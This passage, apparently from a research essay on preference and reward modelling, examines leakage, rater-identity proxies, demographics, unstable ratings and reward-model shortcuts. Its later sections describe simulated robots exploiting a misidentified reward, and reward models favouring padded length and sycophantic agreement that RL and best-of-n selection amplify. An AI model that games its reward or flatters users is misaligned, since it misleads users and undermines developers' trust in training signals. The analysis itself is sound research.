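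Kapoor and Narayanan class the pneumonia networks as a case of sampling bias, which they treat as a form of leakage, so their idea of leakage overlaps with confounding. Some of these errors affect a predictive gain less than they affect a model's overall accuracy. If duplicates help the model equally with and without the deliberation score, they don't change the gain. But a response time of 48.317 seconds may be almost unique, in which case the score would help a flexible model match a duplicate to its copy in the training data and reproduce the recorded choice.

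In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak. The list does not show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it consists of reviews that found errors. It probably also misses many cases, since most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code.

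### A published advantage that disappeared

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars from facts about a country, such as its GDP and poverty rate. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Of the 124 papers Kapoor and Narayanan found, 12 focused on predicting civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete data and code. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were better, and only those four had errors.

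Most of the errors involved missing data. Countries at risk of war often have gaps in their statistics, which researchers commonly use software to fill with estimates. One team filled the gaps in its training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset with gaps already filled. The estimates for one set can then contain information from the other. If the software also uses the record of which countries went to war, an estimated GDP may contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The fourth team used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

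Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the models. In three cases, the complex models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones exploited them better. The original comparison had measured this difference rather than the one the researchers claimed.

### Criterion contamination

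Psychologists who study hiring have long known a related problem called *criterion contamination*, in which something irrelevant affects the outcome used to judge a test. For example, a supervisor might see her new employees' test scores before rating their work. If she gives high scorers the benefit of the doubt, the test will predict her ratings even if the scores are unrelated to how well people work.

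In this example the score affects the criterion, whereas in the chest-tube example the outcome affects the signal. Mutual information is symmetric, so the predictive gain is the same whichever way the causation runs. The closest match in Kapoor and Narayanan's list is illegitimate inputs, though they mostly mean inputs that reveal the outcome rather than change it.

The company would contaminate its criterion if a senior rater reviewed every choice made in under ten seconds and replaced those she disagreed with. The deliberation score would then improve predictions by indicating which choices were likely to reflect the senior rater's taste. If the company kept the original choices, it could check for this by measuring how much the score improves prediction of them.

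### Reading time and the confirmation screen

Answer length is an obvious confound for the deliberation score because it affects response time and perhaps also choice. Suppose raters tend to prefer the longer answer, and pairs with more text also tend to differ more in length. Raters will then take longer on pairs with more text, and their choices on those pairs will be easier to predict. A model that gives more weight to the gap between the answers' scores when the rater is slow will therefore have a lower loss, even if every rater is equally careful.

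Length is visible in the text, so it can produce a gain only if the model uses it poorly. The company could check this by giving the model exact word counts as separate inputs. If length is responsible, most of the gain should disappear. The original gain should also be much larger across the whole dataset than among pairs of almost equal length, just as the pneumonia network did better on two hospitals combined than within either one. A gain that survives these checks might still come from something that isn't visible in the text, such as a slow office computer used by raters with stricter training.

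Leakage would affect the data differently. Suppose that choosing the second answer opens an extra screen asking the rater to confirm, and the recorded time includes this step. Raters choose each answer equally often, but 70% of choices for the second answer now fall in the slower half of the data, compared with 30% of choices for the first. A model given the order of the answers, but no other useful information, can use the response time to lower its loss from 0.693 to 0.611. This gain of 0.082 nats is almost four times the gain in World A, but none of it comes from the rater's thinking. The extra time can't help in this way if the model doesn't have information about which answer came second.

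The company could spot the leak by checking whether slow choices favour the second answer regardless of what the answers contain. Very short times should also be rare among choices for the second answer, since each includes the time taken to dismiss the screen. If the company also logs when the first click happens, it can recalculate the score from that, which would remove the gain from the screen but keep any gain from answer length.

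## When does a signal merely reveal who the rater is?

Even if the company fixed its clock and controlled for answer length, its deliberation score could still predict choices only because it reveals who the rater is. Raters have different preferences, so a model can use any clue to a rater's identity to predict that rater's choices.

A *group proxy* is a signal that stands in for a category of people who tend to choose alike. In World B, response time was a proxy for age group. The gain in predictive power there would carry over to new raters from the same population, because the older ones would also tend to respond slowly and choose the accurate answer.

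An *identity proxy* is a signal that identifies a person whose earlier choices were in the training data. Suppose the company has four raters, who take 41, 52, 63 and 74 seconds on average, and gives its model each rater's average instead of the time for each comparison. The fastest and slowest raters choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and the other two choose it 40% of the time. A model that learns a separate rate for each average lowers its loss from 0.673 to 0.587, even though accuracy does not steadily rise or fall with speed. Now suppose the company hires new raters who work at the same four speeds, but at each speed half of them choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time and half choose it 40% of the time. The model's loss on their choices is 0.766, compared with 0.673 if it had never received the averages.

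### Five rating tasks with and without demographics

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, studied which kind of proxy a rater's demographic details provide. They combined five published datasets, containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 raters. The raters had judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of conversations with chatbots, and how positive or negative tweets were.

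The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer used in reward models, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times and scored it by macro-averaged F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

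They first tested the models on new texts rated by people whose other ratings were in the training data. The demographic attributes improved prediction on all five tasks, but the ID number improved it much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. The researchers then held out raters instead of texts. For these new raters, the attributes improved prediction by a negligible amount at most. (The ID could not help either, since the model had never seen it before.)

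Orlikowski and colleagues examined what the models had learned from the attributes by comparing known raters who had common combinations of attributes with those who had unique ones. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a white non-binary person aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. The attributes helped most with the unique raters and brought no consistent or substantial gain for raters with the most common combinations.

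If the models had learned how different groups rate texts, ratings from people with common combinations of attributes should have been the easiest to predict, because the training data contained several people with each combination. That knowledge should also have helped the models predict new raters' ratings. But when only one person has a combination, a model can learn what the whole combination implies only from that person's ratings. The models could still have added up separate effects of age, race and other attributes, but those effects would have improved predictions for the common combinations too. The results therefore suggest that the attributes mostly served as a substitute for the rater's ID.

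The attributes added nothing to the ID, but this is weaker evidence than the other results. Once a model has learned that rater 72 is strict, her age group adds nothing to the prediction, even if it may have made her strict, so a real group effect would also have been redundant. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention that the unique raters may have had experiences, linked to their rare combinations of attributes, that affect their ratings more. That could be true, but a model would still have learned about those experiences from one person's ratings, not from a group.

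The study could have missed some group effects because it covered only four attributes and all its raters were in the United States. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, note that the sentiment dataset, which supplied more than half of the raters, recruited only people over 50, so it could not show how young and old raters differ. The tests on new raters were also small. For the safety task, the models learned from 86 raters and predicted the ratings of 25 others. A modest group difference might not show up among so few people, and training the model 30 times does not add raters.

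### The ecological fallacy

Many studies have found that demographic groups rate texts differently on average, but even a real difference between group averages may be little help in predicting any one member's ratings. This may be why the attributes helped so little with new raters. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is also true of its members is known as the *ecological fallacy*, which W. S. Robinson described in 1950.

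Suppose raters' typical offensiveness scores average 3.0 in one group and 3.3 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 500 raters per group, the difference would be almost five times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if scores follow a bell curve, a random rater from the stricter group would be stricter than one from the other group only 58% of the time. Group membership would account for about 2% of the variation between raters.

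*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found effects of roughly this size in three datasets. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between ratings of the same text. Overall, two raters agreed 63–71% of the time, and raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups.

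Wang and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of the text's average rating, a shift associated with the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics cannot explain. For a single rater, the remainder is usually much larger than the shift. Averaging over *n* raters divides the variance of the remainder by *n*, if the remainders are independent, but leaves any shift those raters share. A model given the raters' demographics may therefore predict average ratings better but predict individual ratings hardly any better.

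Their results fit this account. When they described each rater's demographics in the prompt, language models' balanced accuracy on individual ratings rose only from 58.7% to 58.9% at best (guessing gives 50%). But the squared error in predicting a text's average rating fell from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. The researchers had not trained these models on the raters' answers, so the models probably weren't recognising individuals.

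But some of this improvement may have had little to do with knowledge of groups. The demographic details also improved the models' direct estimates of how people in general would rate a text, even though those estimates should not depend on who the current rater is. Without the details, the models estimated that fewer than one person in ten would be offended for 37.1% of texts, when this was true of only 16.8%. With the details and a prompt to reason about them, the models made this estimate for 25.6% of texts. Perhaps any description of a person, accurate or not, would have made the models expect more disagreement.

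In an earlier study, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 5,002 people's judgments of whether online comments were toxic, with a separate output layer for each rater. Adding layers for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and random groups did about as well as real ones. The researchers concluded that a person's group may add little once a model has examples of that person's own ratings. They still thought group attributes could provide a starting estimate, which would be most useful for someone with no past ratings.

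Such an estimate may be poor if it comes from a stereotype. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 language models' predictions with the actual spread of ratings in each demographic group. Telling a model the rater's demographics tended to move its predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. It could also make the predicted ratings for a group too uniform. For example, of four women who rated a Reddit comment about laws restricting what women do with their bodies, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told that the rater was a woman, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

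### Studies in which demographics helped

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reported nearly the opposite result to Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study. Fleisig and colleagues trained a language model to predict how offensive individual raters would find online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. Some versions received the rater's demographics, including political leaning and the importance of religion. Others received the rater's answers to a survey about their experience of online content, such as whether they consider toxic comments a problem.

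| Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The dataset did not identify raters, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned an ID to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater. Because the IDs were derived from the answers, they added no information to them, and a model that made perfect use of its inputs would have ignored the IDs when it already had the answers. The IDs made predictions worse because this model had difficulty with arbitrary numbers, so the result doesn't show how much a rater's identity reveals. Fleisig and colleagues offer a similar explanation and cite Jury Learning, an earlier system that learns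 its own numerical representation of each rater. On the same dataset, its error was 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 when it also had IDs.

Raters in this dataset also judged only about 20 comments each, compared with at least 40 on average in each of the five datasets in the 2025 study. A model needs enough of a person's ratings before their ID becomes useful. Llama 3 8B was also much larger than the model Fleisig and colleagues used, which may have made it better at linking an ID to a person's habits.

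The improvement from combining demographics and survey answers could come partly from recognising individuals. Fleisig and colleagues put about 91% of the comments in their training set, so a rater with 20 comments would have had about 18 of them there. Since the answers were nearly unique to each rater, the model could have used them to identify raters. The poor results with IDs count somewhat against this explanation, though a language model may link ratings to a description of a person more easily than to a number.

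Some of the differences may also be due to chance in training. A model that received only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the model with no information about the rater, even though it could have matched that model by ignoring gender. The improvement from demographics alone was smaller than this unexplained increase in error.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reply to the 2023 study that used separate layers for each rater. They argue that about 20 ratings are too few to train a layer, and that researchers should combine many attributes instead of examining one at a time. Their own model did this and predicted individual judgments of hate speech with an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text.

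Most of that difference seems to come from a weak comparison model. When Zhang and Çöltekin processed the text with another language model, RoBERTa, the score was 0.702 without demographics and 0.710 with them. The gain for toxic comments was somewhat larger, from 0.613 to 0.645. Almost all the raters in their hate speech test set also had other ratings in the training set. Their criticism of the separate layers is reasonable, but combining more attributes also makes individuals easier to identify, so better predictions for known raters do not show which explanation is right.

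Combinations of attributes can quickly become unique to one rater. One dataset in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of how doctors talk to patients. Its 589 raters had 478 different combinations of attributes, including their trust in doctors, so at least 367 raters had a combination that no one else had.

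Their toxicity dataset is better suited to finding group effects because it has 17,172 raters and about 2,500 combinations, or roughly seven raters per combination, and only 40% of the raters overlapped between the training and test sets. Xu and colleagues built a model that sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks, chosen partly by the rater's demographics. On toxicity, it outperformed all the other models they tried, in every demographic group. This is probably the best evidence here that a model can learn something useful about groups, but it isn't conclusive, because their model also learns a representation of each known rater and differs from the competing models in more than its use of demographics.

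A person's history may be more useful than any description of them. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found that demographic details predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social norms better than other things the users had disclosed about themselves, but that five similar comments by the same user predicted them better still.

### Race in medical images

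In these studies, the researchers knowingly gave their models demographic information, but a signal can also carry such information without anyone adding it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can accurately predict a patient's race from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. A network given these images may therefore still be able to predict race after a hospital deletes it from its records.

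A network trained to detect a disease could use race as a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks used the hospital. This could happen if race is related to the recorded diagnosis in the training data, for instance because some groups have less access to care. The finding does not show that such a network does use race.

Later work suggests that networks can predict race from medical images indirectly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied similar methods to ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data, and inferring race from those. Such a proxy can fail at a new hospital if those characteristics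 are distributed differently there.

Even a few simple measurements may reveal a person's demographic group. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Reading speed, age and identity

A response time is just as simple, and it could easily carry information about age even if the company never asks for anyone's age.

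If the company in World B counted every slow rater's choices twice, raters over forty would get 58% of the total weight, even though they make up half of the pool. The company would also be wrong about individuals. Slow raters as a group choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, but each slow rater over forty chooses it 80% of the time and each younger one 40%.

Response times could also identify individual raters, depending on how the company calculates its score. A single time identifies a rater poorly because it also varies with the text and with interruptions. Suppose raters' habitual times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and each rater's times vary by the same amount from one comparison to the next. Then differences between raters account for half of the variation in single times, but 98% of the variation in raters' averages over 50 comparisons.

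Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found a similar effect of averaging with a different kind of habit. They trained a classifier to tell which of four people had labelled a pair of sentences and explained the label. It was right 57.3% of the time from one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, show that a few ratings can be enough to re-identify a user of a recommender system.

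If the company gives its model each rater's average time, the average can serve as an ID even if it measures speed poorly. The same number appears beside all of that rater's choices, and probably beside nobody else's, so a flexible model can learn the rater's preferences from the training data and apply them to the test data. This may be useful if the company only wants to predict its current raters' choices, though an actual ID would be simpler, as in reward models built for individual users.

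To try to rule out identification, the company might add rater IDs to its model and check whether the deliberation score still helps. If the gain disappeared, the result would be ambiguous. Some raters may be consistently more careful than others, in which case the IDs would make even a good measure of care redundant. Testing on new raters avoids this problem because the model has no history on them. But a gain among new raters could still arise because the score is a proxy for a group trait such as age.

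## Can a preference model predict choices well and still misread what people value?

Developers judge a preference model by how well it predicts raters' choices. A model can do this well and still misread what people value, because the choices may not reflect the raters' values, or the model may rely on cues that have little to do with those values.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, given months apart, were often only weakly related. Many people apparently had no stable opinion and answered because someone had asked. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much the same happens when people rate chatbots. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot to raise a score learned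 from people's judgments. The paper argues that researchers have worked hard on how to combine ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

They call a response with no preference behind it a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for instance when a rater misunderstands it. To tell these from genuine preferences, they recommend checking whether a rater responds consistently when the same item is repeated, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the two answers swap places, and across different items that involve the same value.

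Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair if their two scores differed by at least 15 points.

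By this count, raters were inconsistent on 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common the problem is. In an appendix, applying the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives a rate of 54.9%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of these pairs were not equally harmful. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records its pupils' grades and the other asks what personal details it holds, so a thoughtful rater should score them differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

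Exact repeats are better evidence. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as artifacts. Only one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view. One of the constructed preferences involved a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other.

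These categories depend on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so the pattern is partly a result of their method. A score might also depend on the rest of the conversation. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases don't show what share of all ratings reflect no real preference.

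### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors don't cancel out when developers average many ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

But "consistent" means something different here, because the raters never scored the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. If five privacy prompts range from harmless to serious, a rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. That rater could look very inconsistent by this measure yet give the same scores a month later. A strict rater who gives almost every serious prompt a score near 100 has little room to vary within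 serious themes. So the 13-point gap may partly reflect how the measure works.

They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to an appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view of whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%, so the 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts together. Flips should also be more common in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts.

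The study by Ghafouri and colleagues gives good evidence that some people's ratings are unstable, but weaker evidence about how much that instability distorts the overall result. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that inattention explains the inconsistencies. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, though an inattentive rater's scores would be just as poor a guide to values. A more serious objection is that existing statistical models of noise are adequate, since they can give each rater a different error rate or allow for items that produce more errors. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories need different remedies. For example, developers should discard a non-attitude but fix a task that confuses people. They add that ordinary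 noise models deal poorly with errors that lean towards leniency.

The point about leniency isn't decisive because a model can include a separate level of strictness for each rater. The need for different remedies is a better reply. Noise models treat what they can't predict as error, but some of the errors that matter here are predictable. If most raters react to the same alarming word, a noise model will count that reaction as part of their preferences.

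Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a rating means what the developers think. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a repeat test. Still, such a test is cheap. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### When a signal predicts mistakes

A signal can lower a preference model's loss by predicting which recorded choices are mistakes, and this is easy to confuse with measuring values.

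Suppose every rater in the company's pool would choose the more accurate answer after enough thought. In practice, slow raters choose it 70% of the time, while quick raters click whichever answer appears first 70% of the time, regardless of content. The more accurate answer appears first in half the comparisons. A model given the order of the answers but not the deliberation score has an average loss of 0.652 nats. Adding the score lowers the loss to 0.611 nats. This gain of 0.041 nats is about twice the gain in Worlds A and B.

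All the raters value accuracy equally, and the score improves prediction by helping the model predict careless clicks. Someone who took this gain as evidence about values might wrongly conclude that quick raters care less about accuracy. A perfect record of what each rater would choose on reflection would not lower the loss at all, because it would be the same for everyone. Ranking signals by predictive gain would therefore place the score, which tracks raters' mistakes, above a record of what they value.

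Wording effects can mislead in the same way. PluriHarms includes two versions of a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The versions differ slightly in their technical terms, and their average harm ratings were 80 and 65. A model trained to predict these ratings would reduce its error by learning the 15-point gap, even if nobody considers one version worse on reflection.

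A rater's personal traits could seem to measure values when they track sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. They interpret such patterns as real differences in perspective, which is plausible. But the same pattern could appear if these people reacted more strongly to certain words, and one rating per prompt isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

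### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

A model can also learn the wrong thing from entirely correct labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots. They used each task's predefined true reward to label the better of two recorded attempts, and later to check what a robot had learned.

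They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons per task, then tested it on comparisons between new attempts. Next they trained two robots by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. One robot learned from the network's reward and the other from the true reward.

| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
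|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots had learned to earn high rewards from the network. In the feeding task, the network gave the robot trained on its rewards an average of 277, but gave the successful robot only 124. Their true rewards were −27 and 129, respectively.

The feeding robot had learned to move its spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it. Almost all the attempts in the training data approached the mouth from the front. Suppose three of them ended with the spoon 10 cm, 2 cm and 0 cm in front of the mouth. The correct rule is that a smaller distance is better, but the network had learned roughly that a smaller *signed* difference is better, where positions behind the mouth count as negative. Both rules rank these three attempts in the same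 order. But a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth has a signed difference of −20, so the network's rule ranks it above a spoon in the mouth. The test attempts came from the same process as the training data, so they rarely exposed the error.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it. The network had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones. But fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, so the robot learned to earn a very high reward by spinning its arm far faster than in any recorded attempt.

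Removing inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't fix the feeding task, where the network misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Errors in the labels made performance worse, and accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor indicator of these problems. Some networks that reached 99.5% accuracy led to worse robot behavior than networks that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%.

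The study used small networks and simple tasks, and the researchers suggest that more varied data would help. It still shows that high accuracy on new comparisons can occur alongside almost complete failure, even when nothing is wrong with the labels.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

Recent studies of language models find a less extreme version of the same problem. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors unlikely to do harm.

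The effect of a reward model's error depends on which answer it misjudges. Overrating an answer that the chatbot almost never gives has little influence on training. Some errors even help. A chatbot that often gives a mediocre answer may settle on it if the answer earns a fair reward, so wrongly giving that answer a very low score can push the chatbot toward a better one. Shang and colleagues prove both results for a simplified kind of model. An accuracy score treats these errors the same as one that makes training much worse.

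The experiments used another reward model in place of people's true preferences, both to score accuracy and to measure improvement. Since both measurements used the same standard, a mismatch between standards can't explain the weak correlation, but the correlation might be different with real people.

A reward model's accuracy predicts results much better in some settings than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers a language model had written. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning instead, accuracy helped identify the poor ones, but reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot being trained.

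The choice of test also matters. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in trained models' performance, while accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. So accuracy is a useful guide when the test resembles the eventual use, especially when the reward model only picks among existing answers.

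### Length and agreement with the user

Length is the best-known shortcut in reward models. In preference datasets, the chosen answer tends to be the longer one, so a model can predict choices fairly well by favouring long answers.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. A model that scored only correctness would prefer both correct versions to the wrong one equally often, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but often preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen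 training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods of suppressing this preference lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. This is some evidence that length is informative about quality, but "accuracy" here means agreement with raters. If raters sometimes favour padding, a model that stops favouring it will lose accuracy even though it has improved. The results on the mathematics problems are clearer evidence of overcorrection, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what raters like.

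The same ambiguity affects claims about added signals. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave a reward model four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. Together they raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Length alone raised it to 0.77 and toxicity alone to 0.80. All four can be computed from text the model already had, so they made existing information easier to use. The gains suggest that raters' choices are related to these features, but they do not show whether raters wanted longer answers or something that longer answers usually contain.

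Reward models also tend to favour *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. Fein and colleagues found it in all five of their models. It can arise despite labelling instructions against it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between answers using written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model with separate, readable weights for different qualities of an answer, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. A reward model that predicts such labels more accurately may depart further from the principles the labels were meant to follow.

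### From forecast to target

A shortcut may do little harm when a model is used only to predict choices. Suppose a reward model always scores agreement with a user's false claim above a correction, but such claims appear in only 1% of test comparisons. The shortcut can then reduce the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with false claims in 20% of its answers, and a reward model always scores those answers above ones that disagree. If a developer has the chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will agree with the false claim 97% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 does (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Real reward models are less one-sided, but keeping only the top-scoring answers amplifies even a modest bias toward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this bias by comparing reward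 models' scores for 64 answers that endorse a user's mistake and 64 that correct it, and finds that it varies with the subject and with how the user applies pressure.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes what the chatbot writes. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the accuracy figure describes answers like those in the original data, while training moves the chatbot towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including kinds that were rare or absent in the data. As training continues, the learned reward may keep rising while quality by a better standard levels off and then falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this typical result, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in 2023. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the damage but doesn't correct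 the reward.

This is why the practical defence of prediction, which holds only while conditions stay the same, doesn't carry over to training.

The company would face this problem as soon as it used its preference model as a reward model. No rater is present during the chatbot's training, so the company has to choose a value for the deliberation score. It would naturally choose "slow", hoping to train the chatbot on the preferences of careful people. In the earlier example, where the more accurate answer was always the longer one, this setting adds about 0.85 to that answer's score, and the company can't tell from the loss whether the model is rewarding accuracy or length. A chatbot in training can write a longer answer without making it more accurate, so if the model had learned to use length, the company would be rewarding padding.

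## Which tests on existing data can rule out the rival explanations?

The company can check many rival explanations of its predictive gain without running an experiment. It should start with the checks that take the least work, because a deliberation score that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

### A stronger baseline

The easiest check is to compare the model that includes the deliberation score with the best model the company can build without it. The second model should include exact word counts, the order of the answers and whatever the company knows about its raters, and the developers should tune it just as carefully. If the gain disappears, the score was only supplying information that these inputs already contain.

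*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the wrong baseline can be. It tests whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants, using 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and another written to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the asker's wishes, they rated the answers that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

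The strongest reward models scored 70–75% without seeing the user's profile, where guessing would score 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal wishes and general good sense. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, and most people would find that advice helpful. Quality may also have contributed, since the answers that ignored the user's wishes scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the general measures. A simple classifier that saw only how often an answer used words such as "the" and "of" could tell these answers from the ones that respected the user's wishes 61–65% of the time.

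A personalised model could score 74% on this test, 24 points above chance, without using any information about its users. To rule this out, its developers would have to compare it with the same model without the user profile. When Ma and colleagues added raw profiles to general reward models, accuracy fell.

A weak baseline can also make a small gain look important. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) predicted which answers people in the PRISM dataset would rate higher. A basic model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information they tried raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. If they had compared a flexible personalised model with the basic one, they could easily have credited the personal information with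 most of that improvement.

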